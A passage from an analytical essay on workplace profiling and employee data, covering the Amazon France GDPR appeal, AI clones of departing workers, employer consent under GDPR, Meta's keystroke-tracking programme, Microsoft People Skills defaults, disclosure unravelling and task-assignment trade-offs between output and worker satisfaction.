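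Amazon appealed and said it used the idle-time signal to find problems in the supply chain. It still promised to raise the threshold to 30 minutes and switch off the speed signal, as SecurityWeek reported.

The appeal ended on 23 December 2025, when the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut Amazon's fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* quotes the ruling. The court found all three indicators lawful. It held that the 1.25-second signal caught storage errors and did not dictate how fast people worked, and that ten minutes without a scan was long enough to avoid flagging ordinary short pauses. It described the latency indicator more narrowly than the regulator had, as covering the time just before and after scheduled breaks. But it upheld the finding on the 31-day retention period and called the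 breach "serious negligence", because Amazon could not show why it needed to keep each indicator for so long.

The regulator and the court therefore disagreed about what Amazon could measure, but both found that it had kept too much data. The finding on storage matters more for worker profiles, because a profile consists of stored data. The insurer could keep Ines's average of 22 minutes for a burst pipe, update it after each claim and delete the individual timings. It would find it harder to justify keeping three months of messages to choose between her and Tomas. Both decisions concerned recorded behaviour, though, so neither settles how much an employer may infer about someone's personality.

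### When nine colleagues share and the tenth does not

Even if Ines's messages were deleted, the insurer could still make inferences about her from her colleagues' data. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the organisation that collects their data from the horizontal relations among people who share some feature. Privacy law mostly deals with the vertical relation, through individual rights and consent. Yet much of the value of data comes from the horizontal relations, since data about one person helps an organisation predict and influence others who resemble them. Viljoen concludes that individual choices cannot represent all the interests at stake and that people need collective, democratic ways to decide which uses of data are acceptable.

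Suppose ten people do the same job on Ines's desk, and the insurer asks them whether they are looking for work elsewhere. Ines declines to answer. Of the other nine, who all answer, three say yes. The insurer already holds training and leave records for all ten, and it notices that these three have stopped booking courses and have taken several single half-days off. Ines has also done both, but none of the other six has.

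Laplace's rule of succession gives a cautious estimate from so few cases. If *s* of the *n* people with a certain pattern turned out to be looking for work, the probability that the next person with the pattern is looking too is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the next person is like the others and that every possible rate was equally likely before any data came in. Here *s* and *n* are both 3, which gives 4/5, or 80%. If Ines had not shown the pattern, *s* would be 0 and *n* would be 6, which gives 1/8, or 12.5%. Either way, the insurer has a fairly good idea of the answer she declined to give. If nobody had answered, the rule would give 50%, which is no better than a guess.

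If one of the three job-seekers had also declined, the estimate would have fallen only from 80% to 75%, which would hardly have protected Ines. All of them would need to refuse together, and each has little reason to refuse alone. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum called a version of this problem the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who disclose something can expose everyone who resembles them. *Notes Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, a summary of their argument, adds that people can be "reachable" even when nobody can identify them.

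Totals can reveal Ines's data more directly. Privacy International points out that in a small organisation, a report containing only aggregate figures may reveal almost as much as one with individual figures. If the desk spent 40 hours on calls and the other nine members' figures add up to 37, Ines spent three.

The insurer may legitimately learn some things about Ines from her colleagues. Medicine depends on learning about one patient from others, and a supervisor who has watched three people resign will notice the signs in a fourth. The data might also show that handlers make more mistakes after six fire calls in a day, which would be a reason to give Ines fewer of them. Viljoen's argument allows for such benefits. She argues that ten people deciding separately whether to share their data cannot settle whether the insurer should use a prediction of quitting to allocate work, because that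 use also affects people who did not share. The ten could settle it much better with a rule that covers the whole desk.

### AI copies of a worker

A profile helps an employer decide which tasks to give a worker. The same records can also be used to build an AI agent that does some of those tasks in the worker's place. People in China call this distillation, the machine-learning term for training one model on the outputs of another.

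The best-known tool, colleague.skill, appeared in spring 2026. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that its developer, Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote it in under four hours. It was meant for teams left with "a mountain of unmaintained docs" after a colleague quit.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works. A user gives the person an alias and supplies material such as chat logs, emails, work documents and screenshots. The software can import from workplace apps including Slack, Feishu and DingTalk. A language model then analyses the material on two tracks. The capability track extracts working methods, technical standards and rules of thumb, such as what an engineer checks first when reviewing code. The persona track extracts how the person expresses themselves and deals with others. The software writes each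 track to an editable text file and combines them into a "skill", a folder of instructions that an existing AI agent can load. Users can correct the skill with remarks such as "he would not say that", and the software saves the old version so they can restore it.

The process does not train a new model, so a copy is quick to produce, easy to pass on and easier to inspect than most profiles. An employee could open the files and read them, but only if they knew the files existed. Their colleagues also have an interest in the files, since a chat log contains both sides of each conversation.

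It is unclear how well such copies work. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces anyone or improves later work, and say both questions need further study. AsiaNews (2026), repeating a Sixth Tone story, describes a leading algorithm engineer at the Chinese technology company Baidu, under the pseudonym Wei Ying, whose colleagues fed his code, documents and chat histories into an internal AI system during his last week. Wei himself estimated that the system could take over 90% of his work within a week, and colleagues reportedly kept messaging the digital Wei after he left. *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (City News Service, 2026) reports that a gaming company in Shandong made an AI copy of a personnel specialist with her agreement. A colleague there called the copy "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions.

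An AI copy of a worker can invade privacy even if it works badly. *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, by Luo, Tang and Han, describes a former video editor, Li Yao (a pseudonym), who learned from old colleagues that her employer was still using a clone of her voice in advertisements nearly a year after she resigned. She now spends evenings scrolling through short videos to find and report the advertisements, but new versions soon replace those that platforms remove.

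People like Li Yao may face what Chen (2026), in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, calls a "rights mirage", in which several areas of law appear to protect employees but give them little control. Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, and data protection law is fragmented and uneven. Copyright and trade secret law often favour the employer. The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, rarely extends to an ordinary employee's way of working. Contract law treats a signature as consent even when the employee had little power to refuse.

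Luo and colleagues report that Chinese law lets employers process employee data only where it is necessary for managing staff, and lawyers dispute whether building a copy of a former employee meets that test. A copy may also infringe personality rights if the public can recognise the person from it. That protection could help Li Yao but would be little use to an engineer whose style only six colleagues know. The greatest obstacle is evidence, because people who leave a company lose access to its systems and can seldom show that it used their records.

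The Amazon decision suggests that Chen's conclusion is too pessimistic for at least part of Europe, where data protection law restricted what a very large employer could keep. But that case began with press reports, complaints and inspections of a system that thousands of people used every day. A regulator is much less likely to hear about one folder of text files on a team's server.

Chen also expects distillation to make employees share less of what they know. In an early sign of this, a developer released a tool within a week of colleague.skill going viral that rewrites a worker's documents as "correct but useless nonsense" for the company and keeps the real expertise in a private copy. Luo and colleagues report that the tool drew more than four million views in four days, though this does not show how many people used it. Chen proposes notice, real consent or bargaining, limits on use,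 and compensation, rather than a ban on distillation.

### The employer's reply

Employers have a serious answer to these objections. Ines wrote her messages in paid hours, on the company's system, about the company's customers. If a customer disputes a claim, the insurer must be able to find out what its staff wrote. Colleagues also benefit when the company knows who can do what. A new handler taking a call about a flooded house can find Ines in a minute instead of asking around for an hour. Ines may be offered work that she would otherwise miss because she works in a small branch and never has lunch with the supervisor. Somebody also has to take the fire calls, and if Ines could hide how well she handles them, more would go to a colleague who finds them unbearable.

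This reply is strong when the data concern finished work or skills the job requires. The CNIL accepted that the demands of Amazon's business could justify the scanner system as a whole, including using real-time data to move people between tasks. An insurer has at least as good a reason to know who closed which claims and who holds a certificate in flood damage.

It is weaker as an argument about ownership. An employer owns the sick notes in its files but may not use them to decide promotions. Yu Zehui, a Beijing lawyer whom Luo and colleagues interviewed, says that an employment contract clause giving the company all work products does not automatically let it train AI on an employee's personal information or personality traits indefinitely.

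The benefit to colleagues also depends on what the profile contains. The new handler needs the entry "flood damage, certified" but gains nothing from Ines's neuroticism score. Personality scores from ordinary text are too inaccurate to improve the allocation of claims much, so the intrusion does little for colleagues. The patience score is a harder case, since patience is part of the job and the insurer estimated it from work calls. But a record of how Ines's fire calls ended would probably still be more useful to the insurer than a general judgement of her character, and she could check the record.

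An employer's best argument for keeping a copy of a worker who leaves is that the team still needs to know how the work gets done. Colleague.skill can meet much of that need with a version that includes only the capability track and leaves out the persona. Zhou and colleagues recommend that version where copying someone's style is inappropriate, and say that taking part should be explicit and use should not be mandatory. A team might reasonably want a departed engineer's checklist for reviewing code, but it has a much less obvious need for a copy of how he greeted people.

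## Consent when the employer is asking

Asking Ines for her consent seems to resolve many of the objections to her profile. Suppose she logs in and finds a form asking whether the insurer may analyse her calls, claims and messages "to understand skills and share out work better". She can choose Agree or Decline, and she clicks Agree. How much that click justifies depends on what makes consent valid when the company asking for it also pays her salary.

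Consent is valid if it is free, informed and specific, and if the person can withdraw it without harm. In Europe these conditions are law. Recital 32, an explanatory passage before the articles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), describes consent as a "clear affirmative act", such as signing a statement or ticking a box. Under Article 7, an employer that relies on consent must be able to prove that the worker gave it, and must keep the request distinct from anything else in the same document. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. According to ISW Legal's *Article 7 Conditions for consent*, pre-ticked boxes and bundled consent do not count.

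### Four conditions and a profile that keeps changing

Under Recital 42, Ines's consent is not free if she has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Recital 43 rules out consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. It gives a public authority as its example and does not mention employers, but Ines's supervisor can move her claims and will have a say in her promotion.

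Declining may leave a worker worse off without anyone intending it. The allocation software needs a predicted time for every handler, so if Ines declines, it has to use something else. If it uses the team average, she stops getting the work she is unusually good at. If it treats missing data as poor skill, she gets whatever the other fifty-nine handlers leave.

Consent at work can still sometimes be free. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give the example of a film crew shooting in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent to appear in the background, and anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. The insurer could do something similar by using a rota to assign an ordinary mix of claims to handlers who decline. That would probably work if three of the sixty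 declined, but if thirty did, the team's total would drop and the supervisor would have a reason to ask them to reconsider.

Informing Ines is harder. Under Recital 42, she should know at least who is processing her data and for what purposes. The insurer can tell her that, but not what the profile will contain, because the software has not yet inferred anything when she clicks Agree. She might accept a list of skills but strongly object to a score for patience. The profile also keeps changing after she agrees. Microsoft's People Skills refreshes its inferences about every 30 days, and a vendor can replace the underlying model without employees noticing. The insurer could reduce the problem by showing Ines each new type of inference before using it, though she would then be reviewing her profile several times a year.

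Specific consent conflicts with the main attraction of a profile, which is that it can serve many purposes. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree separately to different operations where that would be appropriate. "Share out work better" could cover finding a Portuguese speaker, allocating fire calls, choosing whom to promote and training an AI agent on Ines's letters. She might well agree to the search for a Portuguese speaker and refuse the agent, but a single button doesn't let her do both. Asking again for each new purpose would be more honest, but the request would still come from her employer, and people who get many such requests tend to stop reading them.

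Withdrawal is the condition that software most often makes difficult. If Ines changes her mind after two years, the insurer can delete her profile, but that doesn't give her the subsidence files that went to Tomas or the experience he gained from them. If the insurer has trained a model on her messages, it can't easily remove their influence without retraining it. The GDPR allows for part of this, since withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. The right to withdraw therefore protects Ines better if she uses it early, but that is also when she knows least about what the profile does.

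### What European regulators accept

The best-known European guidance on consent at work is Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work. It comes from the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced. The opinion says that "employees are seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on the employer. Consent is invalid if refusing it brings a worker any real or potential disadvantage. The Working Party thought such disadvantage highly probable when an employer tracks behaviour over time, which most profiling involves. It concluded that the legal basis for most data processing at work "cannot and should not" be consent.

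The Working Party meant the Opinion to cover freelancers as well as people with an employment contract. It also wrote that leaving default settings unchanged is generally not consent, since consent requires an active expression of will. The Opinion isn't binding, and it interprets the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR made the rules on consent stricter.

In July 2019 the Hellenic Data Protection Authority fined PwC Business Solutions, a Greek company in the PwC accounting group, €150,000. The company had required its employees to consent to the processing of their personal data. The authority found that consent was the wrong legal basis, because the company needed the data to carry out employment contracts, comply with the law and run the business. Asking for consent gave employees the false impression that the processing depended on their agreement. The company had also asked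 staff to sign a statement that the data it held was relevant to their jobs, which shifted the burden of showing that it complied with the law onto them. The authority gave the company three months to correct these problems.

If PwC would have processed the data whatever an employee answered, asking for consent was misleading, even though asking seems more respectful than not asking. Likewise, if clicking Decline on Ines's form would change nothing, the insurer should drop the form and tell her what it is doing and why.

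### The grounds employers use instead

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and employers mostly use three others. They can process data they need to perform a contract, such as bank details for paying wages, and data the law requires them to process, for example to calculate tax. For most monitoring and profiling, they rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against workers' interests and rights in a balancing test.

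The Working Party said the test requires the employer to have a legitimate purpose and to use a method that is necessary for that purpose, proportionate to it and the least intrusive available. The employer must also add safeguards that limit the effect on workers. The Working Party suggested limits on place (no monitoring in break rooms), on data (no monitoring of personal files and communications) and on time (sampling instead of continuous recording). An employer should carry out the test before the processing starts.

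In Ines's case, allocating claims to people who can handle them is clearly a legitimate purpose. Using her flood certificate and average handling times passes the remaining steps fairly easily. Analysing three months of her messages probably fails on necessity, and so does the patience score if a record of how her calls ended would work as well.

When the insurer moves from consent to legitimate interests, Ines loses her veto but keeps a right to object. She needed compelling grounds to object under the old directive, but under the GDPR she only has to give grounds relating to her situation. The insurer must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers. The change also helps her because the insurer has to justify the profile on its merits instead of relying on her signature.

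The employer carries out the first balancing test and is hardly neutral. In RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, an academic who studies algorithmic monitoring in Ireland explains that workers can check the result by requesting the data held about them and the legal basis for holding it. If they complain, the Irish regulator will ask to see the employer's written assessment. The academic also points out that enforcement depends on workers who are willing to test the rules, and that they bear almost all of the burden of doing so.

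### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In the United States, where employers have much more freedom to monitor company computers, Meta did not ask for consent. In April 2026 it told its US staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a program that would record how they used their work laptops. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that MCI logged mouse movements, click locations, keystrokes and periodic screenshots on an approved list of applications that included Gmail and Google Chat. The program covered contingent workers as well as full-time employees.

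MCI was meant to train AI agents to use a computer as people do, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, which AI models handled clumsily. Meta said it would use the data only for that training, and MCI did not allocate tasks or score anyone. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the memo told staff they could help simply by doing their daily work.

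A pop-up on each laptop asked the employee to enable the tool. The top-rated comment under the announcement asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered that there was no way to do so on a work laptop, so staff could not refuse the request. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when employees worried about Gmail, Bosworth suggested they might avoid checking personal email at work. It also attributes the absence of MCI from Europe to privacy law and worker protections there. But Europeans were not entirely unaffected, since Meta told staff in other countries that the tool might capture their messages to American colleagues, HR Grapevine (2026) reported.

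More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the program, and in June Meta relaxed it. Staff could now pause collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or request a full exemption, but reports differ on who could get one. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* describes the exemption as available to anyone who objected. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, limits it to remote workers with poor bandwidth, people who regularly handle sensitive information and people who can't keep a laptop plugged in, so objecting to the tracking itself would not be enough. The narrower account is more likely, since heise online's *After protests* lists nearly the same groups.

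Meta made other changes at the same time. The software would summarise activity instead of recording exactly what people typed, and only a few engineers would have access to the raw data. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had already told staff that nobody was using the data to monitor staff or track their performance, and that models improve by "watching really smart people do things".

Within weeks, an employee found that data from the program was open to the whole company. Meta paused MCI on 22 June, though collection was still running for some users that afternoon. Quartz (2026) reports that the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and performance-related data, and that one employee said it also contained personal tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

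The program had not restarted by mid-September, when Business Standard published *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta described MCI as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if the program resumed. Meta has not explained how it used the data already collected, or whether it trained models on that data.

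Of the four conditions, MCI best met the requirement that consent be specific, because Meta named one purpose and ruled out others. It did worse at keeping employees informed. Quartz notes reports from May that the program collected more than employees had been told and stored the data without encryption. The 30-minute pause was a weak form of withdrawal, because it stopped only new collection and employees had to keep renewing it. As for freedom, Meta never claimed that its staff had a choice, which was at least more candid than the PwC form.

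### People Skills and its default settings

Microsoft's People Skills gives workers more control than MCI did, but it treats them as consenting unless they opt out. According to Microsoft's *Privacy, sharing, and access controls in People Skills*, the software infers skills for eligible employees and shows those skills to colleagues on each employee's profile card, unless an administrator changes the defaults. An employee who objects has to find the "Data and privacy" tab in the profile editor and turn the inference off.

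The feature runs unless the worker opts out. By the Working Party's standard, an employee who has never opened that tab has not consented. An employer could still rely on its legitimate interests, and the ability to opt out would then count as one of its safeguards. It would be a problem, though, if the employer cited the low number of opt-outs as proof that its staff agreed.

Administrators can also turn inference off but let employees opt in, or turn it off completely. Microsoft suggests these settings for regions with works councils, such as Germany. Works councils are elected employee bodies that have legal rights over workplace decisions in some countries. For global rollouts, Microsoft advises administrators to keep the opt-out defaults where possible. An employee in Frankfurt, whose representatives have the power to object, may therefore have inference off by default while a colleague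 doing the same job in Chicago has it on, even if both feel the same way about privacy.

Opting out also covers less than an employee might expect. Hiding a skills profile does not stop the data from going to Viva Learning, Microsoft's training product, if the employer has a licence for it. Administrators, not employees, decide whether to send skills data to Viva Insights, an analytics product, and this data can include inferred skills that the employee never confirmed. If an administrator later stops the sharing, the data already in Viva Insights stays there. Turning People Skills off entirely for an employee permanently deletes that person's skills data from the service, including confirmed skills, so someone who had corrected their profile would have to start again.

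### The case for taking a worker's agreement seriously

Some economists and employers would say that this concern about consent rests on a misunderstanding of what a job is. Ines compared the insurance company's offer with others and accepted a salary in exchange for doing what the company asks, within limits. Ronald Coase described employment this way in 1937, arguing that firms exist partly because negotiating a new contract for every task would be too expensive. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz went further in 1972. They argued that an employer has no more power over an employee than a customer has over a grocer, because in both cases the only sanction is to stop dealing with the other person. On this view, software that decides who gets the subsidence file is just a new way of giving directions that Ines agreed to follow when she took the job.

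The argument also holds that if workers dislike being profiled, a company that profiles them will have to pay more to attract staff, and will do so only if the profiles are worth the extra cost. A worker who doesn't mind can take the higher pay. Many workers want good matching, particularly those whose skills a supervisor has overlooked. Regulators who refuse to recognise their consent take away an option these workers value, and treat an adult who can sign a mortgage without supervision as unable to decide about a skills profile.

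This argument is right about a good deal. Someone who joins a firm that clearly describes its profiling in the job advert, despite a similar offer from a firm that didn't profile its workers, has made a choice that deserves respect. But the argument depends on the worker being able to leave, and on the terms staying roughly as they were when she agreed.

The comparison with the grocer fails because a grocer who loses one customer still has hundreds, while Ines would lose her whole salary if her only employer stopped dealing with her. Meta is a useful test because its engineers have about as much bargaining power as any employees in the world. If individual choice protects anyone from unwanted monitoring, it should protect them. More than 1,500 of them objected in writing while Meta was laying off about 8,000 people, and they got half-hour pauses. The program stopped after a security failure.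 The protest did produce concessions, but the engineers won them by acting together, not by threatening individually to resign.

Leaving is also costly, so a worker may stay without accepting what her employer does. Suppose Ines would pay €3,000 to be rid of the analysis of her messages for the rest of her time at the company, but changing jobs would cost her €6,000 in lost seniority, unpaid weeks and effort. She stays. An observer can conclude that she would pay less than €6,000 to end the analysis, but not that she accepts it. The insurer could then add an AI copy of her writing style, which she would pay €2,500 to avoid, and she would still stay, because the total of €5,500 is below the cost of leaving. If both had been in the original job offer, she would have taken a similar job elsewhere or asked for more money.

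That example also shows why consent is particularly difficult when terms change after hiring. Ines accepted the insurer's direction, and a reasonable employee expects new forms and new software. But agreeing to take instructions about claims is different from agreeing to provide material for a system that may replace her. The academic writing for RTÉ makes this point about Meta, saying that most people did not think they had signed up to produce training data for their successors. The wage argument doesn't help here either, because a company does not usually raise everyone's pay when it installs a new program.

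A firm cannot reopen sixty contracts whenever it updates its software, so the employer has good reason to rely on a balancing test for ordinary changes. But this difficulty does not justify treating the old signature as consent to the new use.

### When silence becomes a bad score

Suppose the insurer solves all these problems by giving handlers their scores privately, letting each decide whether to share their score with the allocation system, and promising never to penalise a refusal. Other workers' choices can still take away a worker's freedom to withhold their score.

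Assume that the sixty handlers' scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that each handler knows their own score, and that nobody can fake one. Each handler wants the system to rate them as highly as possible. At first, the system rates anyone who doesn't share their score at the average, 50. Every handler who scores above 50 gains by sharing, so they all do. The remaining scores run from 0 to 50, so the system, which learns from the data, now rates anyone who hasn't shared at 25, the new average. A handler who scores 30 now gains by sharing, even though 30 is well below the overall average, because it is better than 25. The same process then repeats among those who still haven't shared.

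| Round | Assumed score of a silent worker | Who now shares | Still silent, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 to 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 | 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 | About 4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 to 6.25 | About 2 |

After *n* rounds, only 1 in 2ⁿ of the workers is still silent, and the system treats silence as a sign of one of the worst scores on the team. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how it leads sellers to reveal the quality of their goods, which usually helps buyers. For workers, it means that a right to refuse can give almost no protection to the people who need it, even though nobody has forced them or broken a promise. Ines, with a patience score of 81, shares in the first round for good reasons, but her choice slightly lowers the score the system infers for everyone below her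 who stays silent.

Real unravelling would often stop earlier. Some people dislike sharing for its own sake. If that dislike is worth 20 points to each handler, a worker shares only if their score is more than 20 points above the assumed score for silence. Let *t* be the score at which a worker is just indifferent. The silent workers then run from 0 to *t* and average *t*/2, so

t − 20 = t/2, which gives t = 40

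Handlers who would score below 40 stay silent, and the system rates all of them at 20. They keep their privacy, but as a result, a handler who would have scored 38 gets a rating 18 points too low.

Inertia helps more, and this makes the default setting important. Suppose half of the handlers never change a setting, whatever their score. If sharing is off by default, these people are silent for reasons that have nothing to do with their ability, and they average 50. Among the other half, who choose strategically and have no dislike of sharing, those above some score *t* turn sharing on. Unravelling stops when *t* equals the average score of everyone who is silent:

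t = (50 × 50 + ½t × ½t) / (50 + ½t), which gives t ≈ 41

In the numerator, the first term comes from the half who never touch the setting and the second from the strategic workers who stay silent. A silent worker now gets a rating of about 41 rather than zero. If sharing is on by default, the inactive half all share their scores, and the only silent people are those who opted out. The system can then infer the worst about them, and unravelling is complete. An opt-out default therefore collects data from people who didn't get round to objecting and also makes those who do object stand out.

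In People Skills, employees are better protected if an administrator makes skills profiles private by default, but they can still choose to show the skills they have confirmed, unless the administrator switches the service off for them. Microsoft presents this choice as a freedom, and it is one for an employee with an impressive list. Skills tags are much cruder than scores from 0 to 100, and nobody has shown that unravelling happens in People Skills. It would be most likely where managers search the profiles to staff desirable projects, because an employee with an empty profile would not appear in the results.

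### Rules that a worker's agreement cannot waive

If individual choices can undo one another in this way, some protections have to hold whether or not a worker agrees. The EU has adopted such rules for platform work. Article 7 of its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bans digital labour platforms from processing certain data with automated monitoring or decision-making systems, even if the worker consents. Under the directive's recitals, platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data at all, because these workers often cannot refuse without harming their position.

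Under the bans, a platform's systems may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. They may not process private conversations, including a courier's exchanges with other couriers or a union representative, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They may not predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights such as joining a union or bargaining collectively. They also may not infer ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health or sexual orientation, or identify a worker by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database. The bans apply from the start of recruitment and include systems that only support human decisions.

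Several practices described earlier would be illegal on a platform, such as searching a driver's messages to colleagues for signs of warmth or guessing at union sympathy from who talks to whom. Guessing at a pregnancy from a pattern of appointments would very likely count as inferring health. The legality of Ines's patience score is less certain. Software that detected distress in her voice would be processing data on her emotional state, but patience is a lasting trait, and a platform could argue that it is a skill like any other. Ines works for an insurer, not a platform, so for most of these questions she can rely only on the GDPR's balancing test.

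Rules that nobody can waive can also block help that workers want. A courier might sincerely want an app to notice when he is stressed and offer him a quieter route, but Article 7 forbids this even if he asks. He can still tell a dispatcher that he is having a bad day. If the law let couriers opt in, calm couriers would have the most to gain from doing so, and a platform could start to wonder whether the others were stressed. Because no courier may share such data, a platform can infer nothing when a particular courier doesn't share it.

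## What maximising a group total does to individual workers

Even if every worker's profile is accurate and everyone has freely agreed to its use, software that uses the profiles to maximise a group total can give some people work they dislike day after day. This results from how the software divides tasks to reach the highest total, and it may happen because those people are good at their jobs.

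The simplest version of that arithmetic is the assignment problem. Let vᵢⱼ be worker *i*'s predicted output on task *j*, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if worker *i* gets task *j* and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the values of x that make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Each worker gets exactly one task, and each task goes to exactly one worker. With three workers and three tasks, there are six possible plans. With sixty of each, there are about 8 × 10⁸¹, but standard algorithms find the best plan without checking every one, so an ordinary computer can redo the calculation whenever new work arrives. Real predictions contain errors, as profiles do, but the example below treats them as exact to isolate the effect of maximising.

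### Three workers and three tasks

The table shows an imaginary team of three workers, A, B and C. Each cell gives a worker's output on a task, followed in brackets by the satisfaction they would get from it, from 0 to 10.

| Worker | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (9) | 8 (2) | 4 (5) |
| B | 9 (6) | 5 (7) | 3 (2) |
| C | 6 (3) | 5 (4) | 5 (8) |

The six possible plans have these results:

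| Tasks for A, B, C | Total output | Total satisfaction | Lowest satisfaction of any worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 (the output plan) | 22 | 16 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 (the preference plan) | 20 | 24 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 15 | 3 |

Software that maximises output chooses the output plan, which gives task 1 to B, even though A is the best of the three at task 1 and would enjoy it most. Moving A to task 2 lowers A's output by 2 but frees task 1 for B, whose output rises by 4. A loses task 1 because A is versatile. If A were very bad at task 2, the software would leave A on task 1.

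A and B would both be glad to swap back. A's satisfaction would rise from 2 to 9 and B's from 6 to 7, while C's would stay the same. All three would then have their favourite task, but the team would produce 20 units instead of 22. In this example, the workers' wishes conflict only with the total. In many teams they also conflict with one another, because several people want the same task and a plan that pleases one of them disappoints the rest.

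### The same conflict in real organisations

*Stable Matching on the Job?* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2025) measured the conflict in a large organisation's internal talent market. It compared the matches the firm's leaders would choose with matches an algorithm built from people's preferences. By the firm's preferred measure of quality, the leaders' matches were 33% more valuable than random ones within the same job category. The preference-based matches were only 5% more valuable than random ones, which made them about 21% less valuable than the leaders' matches. But the workforce ranked the preference-based matches about 38 percentiles higher than the leaders' matches.

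The preference-based matches also helped workers develop new skills, whereas the firm's choice, as Cowgill and colleagues put it, "harvests existing expertise". The insurer does the same with Ines when it keeps sending her house-fire claims because she already handles them well.

The harm can be greater when some tasks are much more burdensome than others. *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) examines how child-protection offices in Michigan assign reports of abuse and neglect. The offices use a rotation, in which each new case goes to the investigator at the front of a queue. The researchers used records of 322,758 investigations to estimate how well each of 908 investigators handled high-risk and low-risk cases, then simulated other ways of assigning the cases.

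One simulated plan kept each investigator's number of cases the same but assigned the cases purely to improve the agency's results. Under this plan, 27% of investigators lost at least 10% of their welfare. The researchers also found in a survey that investigators would, on average, trade one high-risk case for about 3.6 low-risk ones. This helps explain the losses, because the same number of cases can involve very different amounts of work. In the administrative records, a caseload one standard deviation riskier than average was associated with a 149% higher risk of leaving the job.

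Matching cases to skill can make this burden heavier for experienced staff. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) quotes a survey of American foster-care caseworkers and supervisors. Where agencies matched cases to competence, respondents said "seasoned workers" became "overwhelmed" and "stressed" by one difficult case after another. If these workers leave, the group loses their expected output, so even an employer who cares only about the total has a reason to consider workers' satisfaction.

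### Adding satisfaction to the total

The most direct remedy is to put satisfaction into the sum with a weight, *w*, which is the amount of output the employer would give up for one more unit of satisfaction. The output plan then scores 22 + 16*w* and the preference plan 20 + 24*w*. The preference plan wins when

20 + 24*w* > 22 + 16*w*, which gives *w* > 0.25

A small change in the weight can change the result abruptly. At a weight of 0.24, A spends the day on a task worth 2 out of 10, and at 0.26 on one worth 9. Whoever sets the weight may not realise this, so it makes sense to try several weights and look at the individual allocations before choosing one.

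In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to act as managers and assign projects to either a human worker or an AI system. For each of 63 projects, participants saw how accurate the human would be compared with the AI, and how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than their usual task. In the first experiment, with 200 people, it took an average of 3.46 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. Participants gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to offering someone a pleasant one.

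The other 600 people also learned whether each project had low, medium or high stakes. The exchange rate rose from 2.96 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high stakes. As weights on enjoyment, these rates are about 0.34, 0.25 and 0.16. The experiment's points are not the same as the units in the example, but if they were, A would get task 1 at low stakes and lose it at high stakes. A single weight for all of a company's work would therefore poorly match how people judge these cases.

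People made these choices about imaginary workers they would never have to face. Any project not given to the human went to an AI system, so no colleague had to do work that someone else was spared. People might well give less weight to A's enjoyment if it meant a worse day for C.

Collins and colleagues gave 21 language models the same choices. Most also traded accuracy against enjoyment, but at very different rates, and nearly all were more sensitive to the stakes than people were. At high stakes, five models never gave a project to the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. An employer who asks a language model to assign work is therefore using a weighting of accuracy against enjoyment that nobody in the company chose, and that may change when the vendor replaces the model.

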